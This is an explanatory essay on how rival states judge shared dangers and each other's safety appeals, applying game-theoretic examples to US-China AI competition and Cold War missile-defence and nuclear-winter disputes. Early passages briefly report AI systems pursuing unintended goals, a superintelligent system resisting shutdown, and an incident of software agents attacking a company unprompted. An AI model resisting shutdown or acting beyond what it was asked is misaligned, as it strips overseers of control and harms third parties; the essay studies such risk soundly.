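# Disagreement about shared dangers and suspicion of a rival's safety appeals

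## What happens when rivals face the same danger

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay that described a danger and called on AI developers to improve their models more slowly. The next day the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, responded by judging his motive and dismissed the essay as a veiled call to "contain" China, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

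Rival states have disagreed about shared dangers and suspected each other's safety appeals since the early nuclear age. A shared danger is a harm that would strike both rivals, whichever of them caused it. Radioactive fallout that drifts over both countries is a shared danger, but a rival's new missile is not, because it threatens only one side. A safety appeal is a call by one rival, in public or in private, for both to show restraint because of a shared danger. A ploy is a safety appeal that the speaker makes to gain an advantage over the listener. The danger may still be real, although people tend to hear "it's a ploy" as "it's false".

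The same text can include both shared and one-sided dangers. Amodei also warned that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the United States and the world, but no government in Beijing could be expected to see its own lead that way.

### The dangers claimed for frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The gravest danger people attribute to it is loss of control. Developers train these systems largely by rewarding results, and a system can learn to earn the reward in ways they never intended, or pick up goals they never gave it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that a system far cleverer than people would have reason to resist being switched off, since that would thwart almost any goal it had. Present evidence comes from systems weaker than that. Amodei points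 to a July 2026 incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's software agents attacked the AI-hosting company Hugging Face, though nobody had asked them to. It is unclear how much such evidence shows about more capable systems. Rendall and colleagues themselves quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

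The next claim is that groups outside any government could misuse AI. A terrorist cell might use a model from either country to mount a cyberattack or design a biological weapon. Accidents between states are another danger. If militaries hand more of their decisions to machines, commanders have less time to think in a crisis. Rendall and colleagues also note that nobody can count AI capability the way inspectors count aircraft or missiles, so two governments could go to war, each believing it had a good chance of winning.

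American export controls limit sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Developers need very large numbers of these chips to train frontier models. Rendall and colleagues describe Washington repeatedly loosening the controls, including by permitting shipments of Nvidia's H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Amodei wanted stricter controls. In his essay calling for a slowdown, he asked Washington not to sell China the chips or the machines that make them, as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

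### The security dilemma and relative position

A state that arms because it is afraid usually frightens its neighbour. Political scientists call this the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe. The neighbour can see the equipment but not the intentions behind it, and much equipment can be used for attack as well as defence. So the neighbour arms too, and the first state takes this as confirmation of its original fear.

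Rivals can enter a self-feeding conflict even when neither side is confused. In *Three Types of Spirals*, Van Evera distinguishes conflicts that begin in the security dilemma, where a state knows its measures will threaten others, from those that begin in misperception, and he holds that they need different solutions. Clearer information can correct a misperception, but it does much less for a government that knows it is alarming its rival and sees no safer choice.

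Rendall and colleagues apply the idea to AI. They write that China does not yet appear to be racing to build AI far beyond human ability, but may feel compelled to if American talk of a race takes hold. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* responds to an earlier essay of Amodei's with the same complaint, that by stressing hostility to China he makes the danger he wants to avoid more likely.

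The dilemma stems from a concern with relative position, which is how far a state is ahead of or behind its rival, not how well off it is. Two countries can both grow richer and safer while one worries that the other is growing faster. President Trump expressed this concern when he said "whoever wins AI, wins" the day after Amodei's essay appeared.

When rivals care about their relative position, even an equal pause can favor one of them. If both states stop for a year, the gap between them stays the same, which benefits a leader that feared being overtaken at the expense of a follower that expected to catch up. A state weighing the proposal therefore has to estimate where it would have stood after a year without the pause, and the two governments may reach different estimates.

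### Two models of a rival

How a state should treat a rival's warning depends on what sort of rival it faces. The political scientist Robert Jervis set out the two standard answers in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). In the spiral model, conflict grows from mutual fear between states that would accept the status quo, so reassurance helps. In the deterrence model, conflict comes from an ambitious rival who reads concessions as weakness, so firmness helps. (The second label is a little unlucky, since deterrence theory in general does not assume an ambitious rival.)

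*The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a teaching handout from MIT OpenCourseWare, describes the steps in each model. In a spiral, one state punishes another, expecting better behaviour, but the target gets angry or frightened and behaves worse. The punisher concludes that it was too mild and punishes harder, and two states with minor differences can end up at war. In the deterrence model, one state makes a concession, and its rival concludes that threats work and makes new ones. When the conceding state finally stands firm, the rival thinks it is bluffing, goes too far and triggers the war that the concession was meant to prevent.

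The spiral and deterrence models imply opposite responses to a rival's safety appeal. A listener who believes the spiral model will suppose that the speaker is afraid, perhaps of the danger and perhaps of the listener as well. Dismissing the appeal would feed that fear, while a matching gesture might calm it. A listener who believes the deterrence model will see the appeal as a probe and expect that, if they slow down, the speaker will learn that raising the alarm wins concessions and come back with a larger request.

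A state that warns a rival about a shared danger also has to decide whether to back the warning with pressure. If mutual fear drives the rivalry, combining the warning with sanctions frightens the rival and makes the warning fail. But an ambitious rival may see a warning without pressure as a sign that the state is weak and tired of competing.

The handout gives conditions for choosing between the models, and two of them conflict in the case of AI. Conceding to a legitimate claim is safer than conceding to an illegitimate one because it sets a narrower precedent, and a request for restraint against a real shared danger is about as legitimate as claims between rivals get. But concessions are riskier when they help the rival take more later. If AI systems help to build their successors, as Amodei says they have begun to, giving up a few months of lead now could mean losing more than a few months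 later. The first condition favours accepting a safety appeal and the second favours caution, and there is no formula for weighing them.

According to the handout, one reason for spirals is that governments tend to believe circumstances forced them to act harshly, and they assume the other side knows this. A state that warns of a disaster it sincerely fears can likewise easily assume that its rival knows it is sincere. When the rival refuses to cooperate, the state then sees bad faith where there may be only doubt.

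In *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*, Gavin recounts that Jervis himself later argued the security dilemma had not caused the Cold War, the first case most readers would have applied it to. So a government that assumes it is in a spiral may be wrong, even in a long and frightening rivalry.

### Why a shared danger should help

In an ordinary arms race, each side has a reason to hope that the other's programme fails, but it has less reason to do so when failure could endanger both. Rendall and colleagues point out that no state has an interest in its rival losing control of an advanced AI system. They cite a Cold War precedent in which the United States made Americans safer by sharing information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, the devices that hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

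An example with invented numbers shows how much a shared danger can affect rivals' choices. Suppose that if both states race, there is a 10 percent chance of a disaster that strikes them both. Each state that holds back cuts that chance by 4 percentage points but loses 3 units by doing so. If only one holds back, it loses another 5 units by falling behind, and the other gains 5 by pulling ahead. The table gives the expected result for one state, first for a disaster in which it would lose 100 units and then for one in which it would lose 1,000.

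| What the two states do | Disaster costs 100 | Disaster costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | −10 | −100 |
| Both hold back | −5 | −23 |
| This state holds back alone | −14 | −68 |
| This state races alone | −1 | −55 |

With the smaller disaster, both states do better if both hold back than if both race (−5 against −10). But each does better by racing whatever the other does, so without enforcement both race. With the larger disaster, each state fears the disaster more than it fears its rival, and holding back is better even if the rival races (−68 against −100). This change doesn't depend on trust. The switch comes at a loss of 200 units, where removing 4 percentage points of risk is worth exactly the 8 units a state gives up by holding back.

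American officials have mostly reasoned as if they were in the middle column. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September 2026, according to the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank. That inference holds if the disaster is fairly small or if one country's restraint would barely reduce the danger, but it fails if the danger is large enough and one country can reduce it alone.

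The example assumes that both states know the size of the disaster and agree on it. In practice, they may estimate the danger differently, so that one decides by the middle column and the other by the right-hand column. The listener may also have reason to doubt the speaker's motive. If the true damage is 100, a speaker can improve its outcome from −10 to −1 by persuading its rival that the damage is 1,000, then racing while the rival holds back. Theorists call it cheap talk when a speaker loses nothing by making a claim and the listener cannot check it. A cautious listener will discount such claims.

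The economists Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023) distinguish two related problems. They use "mistrust" for uncertainty about an adversary's preferences or capabilities, and doubt about a speaker's motive fits this definition. They use "misunderstanding" for problems with what each side believes about the other's beliefs. A sincere government that cannot imagine being doubted has this second problem.

### Four cases

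Whether the danger is real and whether the speaker is sincere are separate questions. Together, the answers allow four cases, and a listener should respond differently in each.

| | The speaker is sincere | The speaker seeks an advantage |
|---|---|---|
| The danger is real | Sound warning: restraint helps both, and refusal leaves both exposed | True ploy: restraint still helps both, but the listener should bargain hard over the terms |
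| The danger is not real | Honest mistake: restraint is wasted, and shared evidence may settle the matter | False ploy: the listener gives up ground for nothing |

People forget the true ploy, an accurate warning that also benefits the speaker. A listener who discovers that the speaker stands to gain has learned something about the speaker's motive (the table's columns) but little about whether the danger is real (the rows). If the listener rejects a true ploy out of annoyance, they still face the same disaster.

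The columns are less distinct than they look, because a sincere speaker can also profit. In a paper on AI competition in 2028, Anthropic urged the United States and its allies to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months over China, and in the same passage supported talks with Chinese experts on AI safety. Amodei was still asking for both in November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which pairs coordination with China on safety with "holding the line on export controls". His company also had money at stake. It had confidentially filed draft papers for a possible share sale, as Outlook India notes in *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. These facts show that he could benefit, but not whether he would have given the warning without the benefit. A useful test is whether he would accept restraint that left his side's relative position no better than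 before. Whether AI systems might escape control is a separate question, which the company's share filings can't settle.

A listener can also distrust a rival's motive for warning of a danger and still believe the danger is real. The Global Times editorial that attacked Amodei's essay warned that shutting China out would itself raise the "risks of loss of control", according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*. In principle, a government could accept talks about the hazard and refuse the chip restrictions that came with the warning.

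In practice, doubts about the danger and doubts about a rival's motives are hard to separate, because each gives a government reason for the other. A government that thinks the danger is small needs another explanation for its rival's alarm, and the obvious one is that the rival is seeking an advantage. Once it believes this, it discounts the rival's evidence, including evidence that might have raised its estimate of the danger.

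## How unequal estimates of a danger block an agreement

Two governments can be sincere and dread the same disaster equally, yet disagree about whether a joint pause is worth having simply because one thinks the disaster is much more likely than the other does.

### When a state accepts joint restraint

A state, call it i, gains from joint restraint if

r × pᵢ × Lᵢ > cᵢ

Here pᵢ is the state's own estimate of the chance of disaster if neither side holds back, and r is the share of that risk that joint restraint removes. Lᵢ is what the state would lose in the disaster, and cᵢ is what it gives up by holding back, including any relative position. The left side is the damage the state expects to avoid through joint restraint, and the right side is its sacrifice.

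Suppose two states have identical interests but estimate the risk of a disaster differently. The disaster would do 100 units of damage to each state. Restraint would halve the risk, but each state would lose 2 units by adopting it. A state breaks even if it estimates the risk at 4 percent, because halving that risk prevents 2 units of expected damage. A state that estimates 10 percent expects to avoid 5 units of damage, so it gains 3 and accepts. A state that estimates 1 percent expects to avoid only half a unit, so it would lose 1.5 and refuses.

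Outsiders can't infer a state's estimate of the danger from its refusal. A state that puts the risk at 10 percent will also refuse if it would lose 6 units through restraint, or if it thinks a pause would remove only a tenth of the risk, while a state that puts the risk at 1 percent will accept if it stands to lose 500 units in a disaster.

An agreement requires both governments' estimates of the risk to exceed the threshold, so it depends on the lower estimate. If the true risk is well above 4 percent and each government has a 70 percent chance of recognising this, both will recognise it only 49 percent of the time, assuming their errors are independent. Rendall and colleagues describe a similar problem in AI development, the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious actor determines the outcome even when everyone is trying to be responsible.

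The threshold also depends on whether a state is leading or trailing in the race. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that either pause or race towards superintelligence, with racing carrying a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Each state pauses once it thinks a catastrophe would be bad enough. If both are above their thresholds they pause, and if both are below they race. In between, both may prefer a joint pause but fear the other will cheat, or the leader may pause while the laggard takes the opportunity to keep racing.

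Roussel and colleagues think the perceived harm of losing control is rising, which would make a joint pause more likely. Much of their evidence is open letters and opinion polls, some from the Future of Life Institute. Two of the researchers belong to the institute, which campaigns for a moratorium.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find a comparable pattern for two firms that agree on the danger. In their model, safety research advances at a fixed pace, and once the leading firm's technology gets ahead of that research, both firms risk a disaster that ends their profits. Among the strategies they compare, racing is the only stable outcome when the hazard is low, and pacing is the only one when it is high. In between, either can be stable, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. They suggest that the results might also apply to the United States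 and China. But two governments that disagree about the hazard may also disagree about which of these situations they are in.

### Paying the doubter

The believer gains 3 from restraint and the doubter loses 1.5, so a transfer of between 1.5 and 3 from the believer to the doubter would leave both better off by their own estimates. The transfer could be money, technology or a concession in another dispute. Environmental treaties have used such payments. *Consensus And Disagreement On The Probability Of Global Warming* (Horowitz and Quiggin, 1992) describes how developed countries agreed under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals, to halve their emissions from 1986 levels by 2000, while poorer countries got a looser timetable and side payments. Those payments made up for different circumstances, though, and no country had to prove what it believed.

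Paying a state because it doubts the danger gives it a reason to feign doubt. A state that privately puts the danger at 10 percent gains 3 units from restraint without any payment. If it claims to put the danger at 1 percent and receives a payment of 2 units, it gains 5.

Knowing this, the believer can offer slightly more than 1.5, which even a rival with real doubts would accept, and keep slightly less than 1.5. Or it can refuse to pay, which brings it 3 if the rival was bluffing and gives in, and nothing if the doubt was real. So it should refuse whenever it thinks a bluff is more likely than not. If it refuses and the doubt was real, both lose a deal that would have suited them.

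To the believer, the demand for payment also looks like extortion, because the believer estimates that restraint would be worth 3 to the doubter even without payment. The doubter sees the payment as compensation for a pointless expense. If they agree on a transfer of 2 and the believer turns out to be right, the doubter gains 5 and the believer gains 1.

In AI, it is also awkward to choose what to offer the doubter. If the doubter wants advanced chips, supplying them somewhat weakens the believer's position relative to the doubter.

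### Agreements that wait for a trigger

A contingent agreement is a promise of restraint that takes effect only if a stated event occurs. It can avoid the problem of payment when the two sides agree on what a warning sign would mean but disagree on whether it will appear.

Suppose both think the chance of disaster is 20 percent if a certain sign appears and zero otherwise. The believer gives the sign a 50 percent chance and the doubter gives it 5 percent, so their overall estimates of disaster are 10 and 1 percent. They promise to hold back only if the sign appears. Restraint would then be worth 8 units to each, because it gains them half of 20 percent of 100 and takes away 2. The believer therefore expects to gain 4 from the promise and the doubter 0.4, so both sign without either compensating the other. The doubter gives up little by promising because it hardly expects to have to hold back.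 The believer expects more than the 3 it would get from immediate restraint because it no longer holds back when the danger is absent.

The believer can also use this disagreement to test whether the doubter is bluffing, by offering 2.5 units now for immediate restraint on condition that the doubter repays 12 if the sign appears. A real doubter, who gives the sign a 5 percent chance, expects to repay 0.6 and come out 0.4 ahead. A bluffer who privately puts the chance at 50 percent expects to repay 6 and end up 0.5 behind, and so turns the offer down. However, collecting 12 units from a rival in the middle of a crisis would be difficult.

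Contingent agreements fail if the trigger comes too late. The example assumed that restraint would still halve the risk after the sign appeared. If restraint would by then remove less than a tenth of the risk, neither side gains by keeping the promise. If waiting reduces the share of the risk that restraint would remove to even just below 40 percent, the believer would rather have restraint now, which the doubter won't accept. The losses from restraint can also grow, and a state on the verge of a breakthrough may lose more by holding back than the 10 units of damage it would avoid.

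Governments may also dispute whether a trigger has been met. If Washington and Beijing had promised to pause when an AI system attacked an outside target without instructions, the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents might have qualified. But a government that wanted to carry on could have called it a badly run test. A state might also hide a warning sign that appeared in one of its own laboratories. A numerical trigger, such as a score on an agreed test, leaves less room for argument, but the score may not track the danger closely.

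### What models of environmental treaties find

Horowitz and Quiggin studied climate agreements between countries that hold different beliefs about how fast the world is warming. In their model, the countries see the same temperatures and emissions but start from different guesses. They can use equal percentage cuts, which are wasteful but easy to revise, or tradeable permits, which are efficient but permanent in the model.

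Another year of data allows a better choice of permanent limit, and this benefit of waiting is about the same whatever a country believes. But a country that thinks warming is serious expects more harm from waiting. So of two countries with the same interests, the more worried one wants to commit now and the other wants to see more data. Horowitz and Quiggin admit that their demonstration is imprecise, but the result is plausible, and it means that a disagreement about danger can look like a disagreement about timing. A government that was merely stalling would probably also ask for more evidence.

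When many countries vote, the one with the middle position often decides the terms. With only two rivals, there is no middle country, and either can walk away.

Most of the other treaty models vary what countries want or how exposed they are, and keep beliefs the same. Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza (2018) give two types of country different sensitivity to pollution and find that any stable coalition is very small. Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet (2025), in *Heterogeneity and global climate action*, find that high levels of action last only if countries' preferences are similar and peer pressure is strong. Otherwise the reluctant countries drop out as emissions start to fall. Their departure immediately weakens the pressure on the other countries, while the damage to the climate comes later. These results concern preferences, so they apply to differing beliefs only by analogy. The analogy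 is fairly close, since a low p has the same effect as a low L in the acceptance condition.

Better information doesn't reliably help countries agree. Dellink and Finus (2012), in *Uncertainty and climate treaties*, note that learning usually hurts cooperation in simple treaty models. One reason is that every country has some incentive to join before it knows who will suffer most, but those that learn they will suffer less then leave. Dellink and Finus reach much more positive conclusions with a model in which regions differ realistically and the winners can compensate the losers.

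A neutral scientific body may not fully solve this problem, because even a well-meaning one can give governments some grounds for suspicion. Vosooghi and Caparrós (2022), in *Information disclosure and dynamic climate agreements*, model such a body on the United Nations' climate science panel. It aims for the best outcome for the world and can stay silent but not lie. If everyone knows that the panel is perfectly informed, it has to disclose everything, because countries would draw conclusions from its silence. But if it might be uninformed, it sometimes withholds findings that would harm cooperation.

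Both sides in climate negotiations get new temperature readings every year, so their starting guesses gradually matter less. AI negotiators lack this advantage because there is no such series of measurements for a single disaster that has never happened.

### Why talk does not merge the estimates

Two honest governments that disagree about a probability could each treat the other's estimate as evidence and adjust their own. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that they must end up with the same figure if three conditions hold. The first is a common prior, meaning that they would assign the same probability if they had the same information. The second is that their current estimates are common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows its own, and so on without end. The third is that both update their beliefs by the rules of probability.

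The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, quoted in Econlib (2015), call a person's opinion "a powerful summary of everything that person knows". So a rival who has carefully studied secret evidence and puts the danger at 10 percent conveys much of what the evidence implies just by stating that estimate.

How far the estimates should move depends on where they began. Suppose the two states once held the same estimate, then saw independent evidence, and now honestly report 10 percent and 1 percent. If both began at 1 percent, only the believer's evidence changed its estimate, so both should settle on 10 percent. If both began at 10 percent, only the doubter's evidence did, so both should settle on 1 percent. If both began at 4 percent, pooling the evidence gives about 2.6 percent. That is below the threshold for accepting restraint, so in this case sharing evidence honestly would rule out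 even the deal with a payment.

Rival governments rarely start with the same prior beliefs. One may see AI as another industrial technology that engineers will gradually make safe, while the other sees it as closer to a new species. Each can hear the other's full argument and still keep its own prior, and the theorem provides no way to choose between the two priors.

Rival governments are also unlikely to have common knowledge of each other's estimates. A government's ministries disagree with one another, and their assessments may be secret. Governments also have reason to discount the estimates their rivals announce, because one that doubts the danger can announce a low figure to demand more in return for agreeing, and one that believes in it can announce a high figure to press its rival to slow down.

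### Where the estimates come from

Estimates differ partly because governments have unequal access to evidence. AI companies usually test new models before outsiders see them, so a government with leading developers on its territory may learn of alarming behaviour first. Fudenberg and Koh show that secrecy about capabilities also harms cooperation because firms that can hide their progress until they release a product can build a larger lead before rivals respond, which makes pacing harder to sustain. Opening the laboratories to outsiders would ease both problems but also give away technical secrets.

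Researchers with access to much the same literature also disagree. Roussel and colleagues cite a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers in which between 38 and 51 percent, depending on the question, saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, while the rest put the chance lower. Washington and Beijing are unlikely to agree more than these researchers do, even if they share their evidence.

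A difference in what two countries stand to lose is easy to mistake for a difference in their estimates of the danger. A country whose banks and power stations all run on AI has more to lose from a failure than one that has barely adopted it. The two may agree on the probability of a failure and still reach opposite decisions. More evidence about the probability will not change that, but a payment might.

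Interest can also shape belief. Rendall and colleagues compare the American technology industry's talk of a race with China to earlier cases in which groups with inside information and a stake in competition exaggerated a foreign threat. They allow that some of the people involved believe what they say. An official whose career depends on a programme will find reasons to think it safe. Researchers may likewise find reasons to think a danger is large if their funding depends on it. Such influences are hard to separate from honest judgement, as they were in the Cold War disputes over missile defence and nuclear winter.

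### The argument that danger is a reason to race

Although a higher estimate of the danger can make restraint more attractive, it can also strengthen the case for competing. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in June 2024 that the United States should compete hard to stay ahead, partly because AI might escape control. His reason, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, was that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". The leader could use part of its lead for safety work at the critical moment, whereas a country with a rival close behind would risk being overtaken if it did the same.

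A small change to the acceptance condition captures this. Suppose the doubter has turned down every offer. The believer can keep to its present pace, which it thinks carries a 10 percent chance of disaster, or sprint for a lead at a cost of 1 unit. The sprint succeeds 60 percent of the time, and a careful leader then halves the risk. Sprinting lowers expected damage from 10 units to 7, so the believer gains 2 units after the cost of the sprint. A state that put the chance of disaster at 1 percent would lose 0.7 units by sprinting to reduce the risk, so in this example the more frightened state is the one that races.

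The weak point is the assumption that the sprint leaves the danger unchanged. If the rival speeds up in response and both cut corners on safety, the risk rises for everyone. In this example, the sprint stops being worthwhile once it raises the risk from 10 percent to about 13 percent. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, argues that racing would substantially raise the risk of catastrophe and make safety research less effective, and that the winner might not gain a decisive advantage. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Katzke and Futerman, adds that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, which is also when people would be most likely to lose control of it.

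*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development and a faster, better-paid unsafe kind. Fear of falling behind helped push them towards the unsafe option. However, the risk fell only on the person who took it, so the experiment is better evidence about competitive pressure than about shared dangers.

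*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) attempts to calculate how much caution a lead would allow. In its baseline model, a leader that pauses alone has 12 months before its rival overtakes it, and the chance of a global catastrophe is 29 percent even if the leader pauses at the best moment. If both sides observe a 24-month pause, the chance is 6.7 percent. When the period of very rapid AI progress lasts 36 months instead of 18, the chance is 49 percent with the solo pause and 26 percent with the joint one. These figures depend heavily on the assumptions, but the risk is much lower with a joint pause in both cases.

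Rendall and colleagues also doubt three assumptions Aschenbrenner had to make about what would follow the sprint: that China would not attack while it was losing, that Washington could then impose a safety regime or disarm Beijing without unbearable losses, and that an American government would choose to use its lead to improve safety. They think the Trump administration has shown little concern for safety.

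These replies are strongest where joint restraint is possible. If the rival will not slow down on any terms, the state that believes in the danger can only choose how to race, and some lead may well be safer than none. But racing ahead weakens that state's own warning, because its rival will find it hard to tell apart a state that fears a 10 percent chance of disaster and wants to lead so that it can be careful from one that thinks the danger is small and wants to win.

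## Two Cold War disagreements about the size of the danger

Twice during the Cold War, American and Soviet officials argued for years about a shared danger that nobody could measure. In the 1960s they disagreed about whether missile defences would speed up the arms race, and that argument ended in a treaty. In the 1980s they disagreed about whether smoke from a nuclear war would block out the sun, which produced no agreement.

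### Missile defence at Glassboro

An anti-ballistic missile, or ABM, is an interceptor meant to destroy an incoming missile. By 1967 the Soviet Union was building an ABM system around Moscow, while President Lyndon Johnson was holding off on a full American one. His defense secretary, Robert McNamara, thought such systems would make neither country safer, because each side would add offensive missiles to get through the other's defenses.

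An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose one state can land 1,000 warheads on its rival, and the rival builds a defence that stops 40 percent of them. If nothing else changes, only 600 get through and the defence saves many lives. But if the attacker insists on being able to land 1,000, it will build up to about 1,670. Both states have then spent heavily, and 1,000 warheads can still get through. If war comes and the defence stops only 10 percent, about 1,500 warheads land, 500 more than if the defence had never been built.

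McNamara relied largely on evidence of what his own country had done. In five or six years the United States had spent about $1.2 billion on devices to help its missiles penetrate defences, and he assumed that Moscow needed a deterrent just as much and would react the same way. In *NAC ABM Briefing MAR 1967* (1967), officials told NATO's council that they thought Moscow ought to be sensitive to the argument, because talk of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour had set off an American build-up that left Moscow relatively worse off.

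Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, had already heard the argument from the British in February 1967, when George Brown, the foreign secretary, asked him to consider a mutual halt to ABM development. According to the State Department's *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs* (1967), Kosygin called the American attitude "obscurantism and misanthropy" and asked what kind of philosophy concerned itself with killing people as cheaply as possible. He said he fully understood that one side's defences lead the other to build new offensive weapons. But he thought perfected defences in every country would neutralise nuclear war, and that any money saved on ABMs would go into offensive missiles. He added that he did not want to build ABMs himself, because they were very costly. An American official took these notes from a British record, so the exact wording is uncertain.

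Johnson and Kosygin met on 23 and 25 June 1967 in Glassboro, New Jersey, while Kosygin was in America for a United Nations session on the Middle East. *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Read)* later summarised what they said about ABMs. On the first morning, Kosygin said that the unreasonable growth of offensive weapons caused far more tension than ABMs did. Over lunch, McNamara made his case and urged limits on both offensive and defensive weapons. The National Security Archive's *Strategic Stability During Middle Cold War* (2021) describes Kosygin as "bemused" by the case. Kosygin asked what mankind could gain from banning ABMs while offensive weapons went on developing (the summary has "defensive weapons", almost certainly a slip). He said he would agree if the United States would consider the whole arms race, and McNamara replied that he was proposing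 that.

Kosygin's recorded complaint at Glassboro was that Washington took a "commercial approach" to the problem. On the first afternoon he was still shocked by a speech in which McNamara had said that offensive weapons were cheaper than defensive ones. People often condense the Soviet answer at Glassboro to "defence saves lives". That phrase fairly describes what Kosygin had told the British, but it does not appear in Read's summary.

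According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Kosygin repeated two days later that the Americans seemed to want to discuss only defensive systems. Johnson told him again that he meant offensive weapons as well, and asked twice when and where McNamara could meet Soviet representatives. Kosygin offered to bring a delegation of experts if Johnson really wanted to discuss disarmament, but said he saw no real possibilities while the Vietnam War continued and the Middle East remained unsettled.

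It is hard to tell how much of this was misunderstanding. In August the American ambassador in Moscow, Llewellyn Thompson, assured his Soviet counterpart in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the United States was not trying to freeze an advantage. Dobrynin agreed that there had probably been some misunderstanding. He thought Johnson should have had McNamara speak to Kosygin privately, since the large audience at lunch had been inhibiting. Thompson pointed out that the lunch had broken up before McNamara finished. But if Kosygin wanted to delay talks, he also had good reason not to understand the offer.

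Kosygin had grounds for suspicion even if he accepted everything McNamara said about arms races. The United States had more intercontinental missiles, and Kosygin had told the British that the Americans were doing less work on ABMs than the Soviet Union. A ban on defences alone would therefore have preserved the American lead in missiles and ended a programme in which Moscow was ahead. In the acceptance condition, this raises c, the sacrifice. Kosygin also predicted that the money saved on defences would go into offensive weapons, which lowers r, the share of the risk that restraint removes.

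### Why Moscow accepted the ABM Treaty

According to the State Department's *Summary* of the period, Kosygin agreed in June 1968 to talks on both offensive and defensive systems. On 20 August he proposed that the talks begin in Geneva at the end of September. The same day, Warsaw Pact troops invaded Czechoslovakia, and Washington postponed its announcement of a summit.

Three months after Glassboro, McNamara announced that the United States would build a limited ABM system of its own, officially to defend against China. In August 1969 the Senate narrowly approved President Nixon's revised version, Safeguard. After talks opened in Helsinki that November, Soviet negotiators proposed a treaty covering only ABMs, the arrangement Kosygin had accused Johnson of wanting. This time the Americans insisted on including offensive missiles. The ABM Treaty of May 1972 allowed each country two sites, with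 up to 100 interceptors per site, and a separate interim agreement froze the number of missile launchers.

The political scientists Emanuel Adler and Joseph Nye explain the Soviet change as learning. They argue that American strategists worked out why defences could be destabilising, and their Soviet counterparts gradually adopted the idea through scientific conferences and negotiations. Some evidence supports this. At one unofficial meeting with Americans, the Soviet participants themselves proposed discussing how to cut back ABM systems and keep them thin. A writer in The Foreign Service Journal (2020) describes Soviet leaders as baffled at first by the idea that limiting defences could be good. The generals had kept nuclear strategy to themselves, so the Party leadership probably first heard the argument in any detail at Glassboro.

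The London notes are hard to reconcile with that account, because they show that in 1967, four months before Glassboro, the head of the Soviet government could already state the argument and say that he understood it. Kosygin might still have had to learn to believe it, or to persuade the marshals, who had lobbied hard for missile defence. Dobrynin hinted to Thompson that the Soviet government had debated the matter at length.

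The other explanation is that Moscow feared American technology and the cost of competing with it. Kosygin complained about the cost of ABMs from the beginning, and at Glassboro he said he was under pressure to spend more on civilian needs. Fear also explains the timing. Moscow showed little urgency about limiting defences while the United States had no system. It pressed for a ban on defences alone after Congress had funded one, and after the Soviet missile force had grown enough that leaving out offensive weapons no longer favoured Washington so clearly. If Moscow had merely learned a new theory of stability, it would have had less reason to reverse its position on which weapons to include.

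Fear and cost therefore explain the change of position better than learning does, though they don't fully explain the treaty. A state that only feared losing a race could have asked for a slower one, or for equal and fairly large defences. Moscow signed an agreement that left most of its territory open to attack, which makes much more sense if its officials had come to accept mutual vulnerability. The balance between the two explanations remains uncertain without records of the Soviet leadership's deliberations from 1969 to 1972.

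The treaty also didn't settle whether McNamara had been right. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, told members of Congress in June 1972 that the treaty "reduces the incentive for continuing deployment of offensive systems" (quoted by the National Security Archive). Thirteen years later, in *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate*, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger (1985) replied that the Soviet Union had since increased its weapons fourfold, which he regarded as disproof of the idea that vulnerability would bring limits. He was arguing for a new missile defence programme, and the United States had also been fitting several warheads to many of its missiles since 1970. His figure shows that limiting defences did not stop the arms race, but not how many weapons the two countries would have built if both had also been trying to overwhelm nationwide defences.

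### The nuclear winter hypothesis

Nuclear winter is the hypothesis that fires started by a nuclear war would lift enough smoke into the upper atmosphere to block sunlight and cool much of the earth for months or longer. Crops would fail even in countries that no warhead had hit. If the hypothesis is right, a state could destroy itself with a first strike even if its enemy never fired back.

The idea came out of Western research. American scientists had studied dust storms on Mars, which heated the upper atmosphere and cooled the ground below. In 1980 others proposed that dust from a meteor impact had killed much of the life on earth. In 1982 Paul Crutzen and John Birks drew attention to the smoke from burning forests and cities. Five American scientists, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, combined this work in a paper in the journal *Science* in December 1983. The paper became known as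 TTAPS, from the initials of their surnames.

TTAPS estimated how much smoke and dust a given war would produce, then how much would stay in the atmosphere, and finally how far the ground would cool. In its main scenario, the two sides exploded about 10,400 weapons with a combined yield of 5,000 megatons, a fifth of it on urban and industrial targets. This produced 225 million tons of smoke, cut sunlight by over 95 percent for more than a week in the middle latitudes of the northern hemisphere, and kept temperatures below freezing for about three months. Even a 100-megaton attack on cities had large effects, although TTAPS used different assumptions about smoke for that case.

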